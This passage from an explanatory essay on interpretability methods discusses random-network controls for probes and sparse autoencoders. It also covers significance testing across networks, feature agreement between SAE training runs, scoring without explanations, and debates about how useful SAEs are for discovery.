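Here T is the score the study relies on, such as a probe's accuracy, and T_obs is its value for the trained network. If the trained network is no different from the random ones, the probability that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any number of random networks, B, but B limits how small p can be. With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

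Three experiments apply the test to linear probes, each using 100 random networks. The first probes for sentiment in 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on the trained BERT did much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. If the threshold was 5%, at least five of the 100 random BERTs must have matched or beaten the trained one at each layer.

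The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. Each probe had only 900 training sentences for BERT's activation vectors, which have 768 entries. The probes could easily have fitted chance patterns in those sentences, which would hide a real difference. The result shows that beating chance is weak evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about it.

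For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers outperform the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but the test measures what the trained layers add. Much of the information is already available from the identity of each token, since a word like "the" almost always has the same part of speech, and it survives a pass through random layers.

The last experiment tested how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained network finished about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the improvement was modest.

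Comparing the trained network with guessing, or with a network whose embeddings were also randomised, would have made it seem that the layers had produced geographical information that was already in the embeddings. The paper lists several other controls, including networks with one random block, partly trained networks and shuffled labels. It recommends that researchers report which controls they used, because each tests something different.

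### Why networks are the units to repeat

The probing experiments used 100 random networks. SAE studies usually compare many latents from one or a few networks, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

Suppose that 100 latents from a trained network have a mean AUROC of 0.80, that 100 latents from a random network have a mean of 0.76, and that the standard deviation within each group is 0.15. All these numbers are invented. Each mean has a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015, and the difference between them has a standard error of

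√(0.015² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.021

The difference of 0.04 is about 1.9 times its standard error (z ≈ 1.9), just short of the 1.96 needed for significance in a two-sided 5% test. Scoring 400 latents from each network would double z to about 3.8 if the means stayed the same.

That would be good evidence that this trained network scores higher than this random one. But the researcher wants to know whether training makes a difference, which requires comparing the trained network with random networks in general. All 400 random latents come from one draw of random weights and one SAE, so anything unusual about that draw affects all of them.

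Suppose the average score also varies from one random network to another, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The next table adds this variation to the calculation.

| Latents scored per network | z, ignoring variation between networks | z, including it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 18.9 | 1.3 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.04/0.03, or about 1.3, no matter how many latents the researcher scores. With only one random network, the researcher could not estimate the 0.03.

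With 20 random networks, the researcher could use the salmon test, with each network's mean over 100 latents as T. If all 20 means were below 0.80, p would be 1/21, or 0.048. If one reached 0.80, p would be 2/21, or 0.095. In this example, we would expect about two of the 20 to reach 0.80, so the trained network would probably not pass. Even if it did, the result would apply only to this trained network. A claim about training in general would also require several trained networks.

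Using random networks as a control takes a lot of compute for SAEs because each network needs a new SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many controls take little compute, but that is because they need no retraining. The SAEs for five versions of Pythia-6.9B at eight layers took 350 GPU hours, or nearly nine hours each. At that rate, twenty random networks at a single layer would take about 175 GPU hours. Five networks would take less time, but they could not give a p-value below 1/6.

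### Agreement between training runs

Retraining an SAE on the same network tests whether a feature depends on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the paired vectors were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B came from SAEs with 131,072 latents.

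Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more latents or more of them active at once, and it grew with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. If one SAE lacks a latent for some concept, a researcher should therefore check SAEs from other training runs before reporting that the model has no feature for it.

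A latent that does not recur can still be meaningful. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many of the others were easy to interpret.

If SAEs with different starting weights agree on a feature, that does not show that the model learned it. Paulo and Belrose used only trained models. SAEs trained on an untrained network would probably also agree on latents for common words, because each word's vector recurs in the activations regardless of the SAE's starting weights.

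Agreement can even come from the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. Another study had found matching features in Gemma Scope SAEs for neighboring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed. If decoder vectors stay partly aligned with their starting directions, as the experiments with frozen dictionaries suggest some do, a shared seed could produce matches by itself.

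### Scoring without written explanations

Intruder detection, the odd-one-out test described earlier, does not penalise a latent such as the Procter & Gamble one for a bad description. In the 2026 version of their study, Paulo and Belrose tested 105 latents from SAEs on a small language model. People found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other snippets were among those that activated the latent most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on only one in seven.

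The study also introduces *example embedding scoring*, a test that needs less compute. A small model turns each snippet into a vector, and the test measures whether activating snippets are more similar to each other than to non-activating ones. The test worked poorly with an off-the-shelf model. After Paulo and Belrose trained the model further for the task, its scores correlated at 0.78 with people's accuracy at finding intruders.

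In the same comparison, intruder detection judged by a language model had a correlation of 0.75, and ordinary fuzzing, which uses explanations, had 0.77. Leaving out the explanation removes one source of error, but it did not bring the scores noticeably closer to human judgment. The embedding test also depends partly on explanations, because the extra training used only latents that had scored well on fuzzing and detection.

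Neither test distinguishes learned features from unlearned ones. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating tokens, so a latent that fires only on "trainers" would be easy to recognise, because the judge would see that word highlighted in four snippets and other words in the fifth. A random network full of single-word latents could therefore score very well.

### What the controls imply about SAEs

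Researchers draw different conclusions about SAEs from the results for random networks and frozen dictionaries. Heap and colleagues blame the metrics, and write that their result "does not imply" that SAEs on real models fail to learn meaningful features. Token entropy and the fixed labels in the board-game and protein studies did separate trained networks from random ones, which supports their explanation.

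Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that current metrics are insufficient, but they are more doubtful about SAEs themselves. They say SAEs failed at their core objective in the synthetic experiments, and they cite problems from other studies, including poor generalisation, feature absorption and weak results in practical tasks. If they are right, better metrics would show more clearly that many SAE features are wrong.

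Part of the disagreement is about whether a network has one correct set of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a question *identifiable* if the available evidence can single out one answer, and argues that most common questions in interpretability are not. If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, a better metric can rank them only by adding another criterion, such as simplicity. Choosing between them may require evidence from interventions. Even if the network has a true set of features, the evidence still has to distinguish that set from the alternatives.

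Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and that most of the disappointing results come from tests of other uses. In one such test, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations.

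Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen subject. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after results like this.

In the successful cases that Peng and colleagues describe, the concept is an output of the analysis. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that conclusion. An untrained network would be a poor control because it cannot write couplets. The claim is about how the model works, so the interventions are the relevant evidence.

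Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction does not settle the value of SAEs. Someone who mainly wants to detect or control known behaviors could accept the distinction and still see little reason to invest in SAEs. Peng and colleagues also point to increasingly good results with known concepts, so the distinction does not perfectly separate successes from failures.

### A fair baseline for discovery

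In their other main example, Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that predict how people respond to texts, such as how many readers a headline attracts. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that a trained model produces for whole texts. They then selected the latents that best predicted the response and had a language model turn each one into a hypothesis.

Movva and colleagues compared this method with using the embeddings without an SAE, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) and n-grams (short sequences of words). The SAE led to more statistically significant hypotheses, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. These baselines are fair for deciding whether the SAE is worth adding, but they do not isolate how much the embedding model's training contributes. Peng and colleagues report no comparison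 with an untrained network.

Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model comes close to such a control, but they scored its latents against existing biological labels. A discovery version would replace the embedding model with one of the same design and random weights, and leave everything else unchanged, including the texts, the number of latents, the explaining model and the number of hypotheses proposed. Researchers would then label new texts for each concept and count how many of each pipeline's hypotheses held up. New texts are needed because a search through 10,000 irrelevant latents would find about 500 that pass a 5% test by chance.

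The untrained network might do better than expected, because averaging its activations over a text roughly records which words the text contains. Results from the random BERTs show that such averages can carry much information about sentiment. N-grams capture much of the same information, so the SAE's lead over them is some evidence that training matters.

The outcome would probably depend on the concept. When Movva and colleagues applied their method to speeches in Congress, one feature responded to people named Katie or Kathryn, and another to criticism of Congress for its lack of progress. As with the animal words, an SAE on an untrained network could easily have a latent for "Katie". It probably wouldn't have one for the criticism, because that appears in phrases as different as "stop the rhetoric" and "kick the can".

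*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses for later testing. A researcher who uses an SAE only for suggestions would not need an untrained control for each suggestion. But the paper warns that a benchmark of usefulness can mislead if it has no null control, and this warning applies to the claim that SAEs on trained models are especially good at discovery. If the untrained network's hypotheses held up as often and people found them as helpful, the findings about headlines would still be true, but they would give no reason to credit the model's training.
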